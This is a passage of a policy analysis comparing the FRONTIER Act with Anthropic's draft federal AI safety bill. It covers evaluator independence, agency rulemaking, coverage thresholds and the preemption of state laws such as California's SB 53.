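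An experiment on pollution audits provides evidence for this worry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a second group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

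The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that payment by the client was the only problem. American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, but since the Enron scandal a board created by Congress has inspected the auditors of public companies. Anthropic's draft gave no one the comparable job of inspecting AI evaluators. Inspection would also be harder in AI. An inspector can check an auditor's reading by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but may have trouble proving that an evaluator missed a dangerous capability.

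State law had much the same weakness. In July, Bullock made a similar complaint about Illinois, where developers will pay their auditors and the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards. He thought the state lacked the capacity to run a complex auditing program for out-of-state technology companies. So the objection to self-certification does not show that Illinois law would have protected the public better than the draft.

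California's SB 813, by contrast, requires a state agency to designate the organizations that will assess new frontier models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If the draft had overridden that law, it would have replaced evaluators chosen by a public agency with evaluators who vouched for themselves. Anthropic later said it wanted states to keep a role in setting evaluator standards, which could have prevented this.

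To get a license under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must submit its methods and staff qualifications to Commerce and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Commerce must revoke the license if new technology makes the evaluator's methods obsolete. The evaluator also loses its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer ignored its advice. An evaluator that was lenient to please one developer would therefore risk its whole business.

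Licensing works only if Commerce revokes licenses when it should. The act makes licensed evaluators almost immune from lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they assessed. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so a careless evaluator would owe nothing. Under a commerce secretary with little interest in AI safety, licensed evaluators could be as lenient as self-certified ones and less likely to be held liable.

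### Rules that only Congress could change

The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce the rulemaking power that Anthropic's draft withheld. Commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. It would publish proposed rules and take public comments before issuing final ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls this authority "narrow", but it would let the government respond to new dangers without another vote in Congress.

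Bullock uses xAI to show why rulemaking power is useful. The company complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way under that law to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. An agency with rulemaking power could specify what a framework must explain, such as which tests the company ran and what result would have stopped a release.

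The lack of such a power matters much more under a ceiling than under a floor. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 under which evaluators test one copy of a model at a time. A year later, it becomes clear that the worst incidents involve hundreds of copies working together, as in the Hugging Face attack. If the federal law is a floor, California or any other state can require tests of large groups of agents. If it is a ceiling, Commerce can still require them if it has the power to write rules. If the new tests counted as outside evaluation, only Congress could have required them under Anthropic's draft.

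An outdated federal rule can burden developers whether the law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules, because no state can excuse them from a test that Congress requires, even a pointless one. But if the law sets only a floor, states can still make up for a weak federal rule by passing stricter ones.

Congress can take decades to update a regulatory law. It passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and did not overhaul it until 2016, although the Environmental Protection Agency had struggled to restrict even asbestos under it. The old law left states considerable freedom to act where the agency had not, and many restricted chemicals themselves. Congress might update an AI law faster because the subject gets more attention, but by early December 2026, after a summer of serious incidents, it had still passed no frontier safety law.

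Rulemaking power is only a partial solution, because an agency can neglect or weaken its rules. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Its preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including companies too small to have any duties under the act.

If Commerce raised the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 would no longer have to file federal reports, and states still could not require it to file them. Developers below 10^26 operations would be in this position from the start.

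### Where the draft was stronger

Anthropic's draft would have covered some of these developers because its threshold was 10^25 operations. The difference in coverage between the draft and the FRONTIER Act would grow as developers learned to train models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. A model with that capability would still have been a frontier model under the draft, but it would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

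The draft's evaluations, every 180 days, would have been about as frequent as the reports the FRONTIER Act requires at least every six months. The draft's revenue threshold was much lower, at $500 million instead of $5 billion. Estimates put about five companies above each bill's threshold today, so the draft's lower threshold would have mattered more later, as smaller developers grew. But the FRONTIER Act requires a yearly compliance audit even from a company with $60 million in revenue if it has spent $1 billion on AI. The draft's revenue threshold would not have covered such a company.

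The draft reportedly also gave evaluators better access to information. The improvement may have been modest, because the FRONTIER Act already entitles them to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, though developers may impose security and confidentiality rules. Still, an evaluator who depends on the developer for information needs a clear legal right to it.

The provisions that Hashim praised, on lab security, containment failures and automated AI research, covered dangers that can arise before a company releases anything. The FRONTIER Act calls on developers to explain how they protect model weights and requires them to report losing control of a model. It does not specifically mention automated AI research, but Cantwell's framework does address it, so Anthropic and one of the Senate's most influential Democrats on AI agreed that this research needed its own rules.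 However, outside evaluators would presumably have checked many of these precautions, and even a good rule on automated research would have achieved little if the evaluator was careless.

### What federal rules can add

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that moving state safety rules to the federal level can be a net gain for safety. Bullock credits him with the point that the federal government needs to start building expertise now. In Bullock's version, AI may create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, possibly within two, and only the federal government has the money, technical staff and constitutional role to deal with them. It cannot build a competent regulator in a few months during a crisis, so it should begin with modest duties, such as reading incident reports and checking evaluators.

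On this view, a federal copy of SB 53 would be worth more than SB 53 itself, because it would give federal officials experience they might later need to handle something worse. The argument partly supports the draft, since Commerce staff would have learned from receiving evaluators' warnings and preparing cases for a judge. They would have learned more if the draft had also required them to decide what counts as a competent evaluation.

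Congress could build the same expertise under a federal floor. Officials at Commerce would read the same incident reports even if California also required reports. Leicht's argument is therefore a good reason to pass a federal law, but it justifies a ceiling only if supporters cannot pass the law without one.

Bullock has also acknowledged that officials can abuse rulemaking and shutdown powers, which is a reason for Anthropic's caution. The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for such abuse. Unless the developer raises a constitutional claim, a judge cannot review the commerce secretary's first order before a final order replaces it. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the secretary may choose the official who runs it. A secretary with a grudge could therefore keep a company's model offline for up to 45 days before a judge examined the evidence. The judge would then consider only whether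 the final order was lawful and reasonable, without deciding anew how dangerous the model was.

An administration that disliked AI regulation could also use rulemaking to weaken protection, by setting undemanding requirements for safety frameworks and licensing evaluators that rarely found fault. If the federal standard were a ceiling, states could not compensate with stricter rules. Anthropic's draft avoided this risk by fixing the requirements in the statute, but that left Congress to correct them.

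### Changes that would answer the objections

Making the federal standard a floor would address more of these objections than any other single change. States could impose stricter rules if evaluators were lenient, federal tests went out of date or Commerce neglected its job. Amodei has since accepted a floor for most areas. But developers would lose the guarantee of uniform rules, which many supporters want from a federal law.

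An expiry date would address Bullock's fear that a law written for 2026 could stay in place indefinitely. The preemption clause in the June House draft would have lasted three years, as Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July bill dropped the limit. If only the preemption clause expired, federal duties would continue and states would get their authority back automatically. Anyone who wanted to renew preemption would have to offer Congress something in return. If the whole law expired, the public could lose the federal rules before state agencies were ready to take over again.

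Three years may also be too long for this technology. A preemption clause enacted in March 2027 would run until March 2030, and Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027. A shorter term would help, as would a rule ending preemption early if Commerce failed to update its standards on time.

A narrower preemption clause would protect state laws that Congress did not intend to displace. Anthropic could limit the clause to catastrophic risk and stop barring states from suspending a model, which would address Calvin's objection about state courts. It could also exempt a company from state rules only where the company has a matching federal duty. This would avoid the gap between federal and state rules that the FRONTIER Act creates for smaller developers.

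The FRONTIER Act's clause also needs work because it bars states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents" without limiting that phrase to catastrophes. The clause might therefore override a state law requiring makers of medical AI to report dangerous malfunctions, which is the kind of result Carson feared for patients.

The clause also forbids "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new because they predate the federal law. This argument would probably fail, because the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting the word "new". Even a perfectly drafted narrow clause would disappoint people who want to keep those three laws or pass stricter versions, because it would override those laws.

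Agency rulemaking would meet Purser's condition that the federal system be able to evolve, and licensing would deal with the competition among evaluators to be lenient. Both would increase the danger of abuse that worried Anthropic. Congress could limit that danger by requiring written reasons and prompt court review. It could also require that evaluators be paid from a common fund and assigned by someone other than the developer, as in the Gujarat experiment. Developers could then no longer reward lenient evaluators with more work, though an official assigning evaluators might favor some for political reasons.

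Developers would not have to publish their frameworks until a year after the FRONTIER Act became law, but the preemption clause has no delay. SB 53 is already in force, so Californians could go about a year with neither the existing state duty nor its federal replacement. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one takes effect.

Congress could leave some of these problems for states to fix if it let them set stricter rules than the federal standard. If it didn't, the bill would need several of the other changes together. Even with licensing and rulemaking, the public would depend on whoever ran Commerce unless there were an expiry date. If the bill had an expiry date but no licensing, evaluations could still be weak for years.
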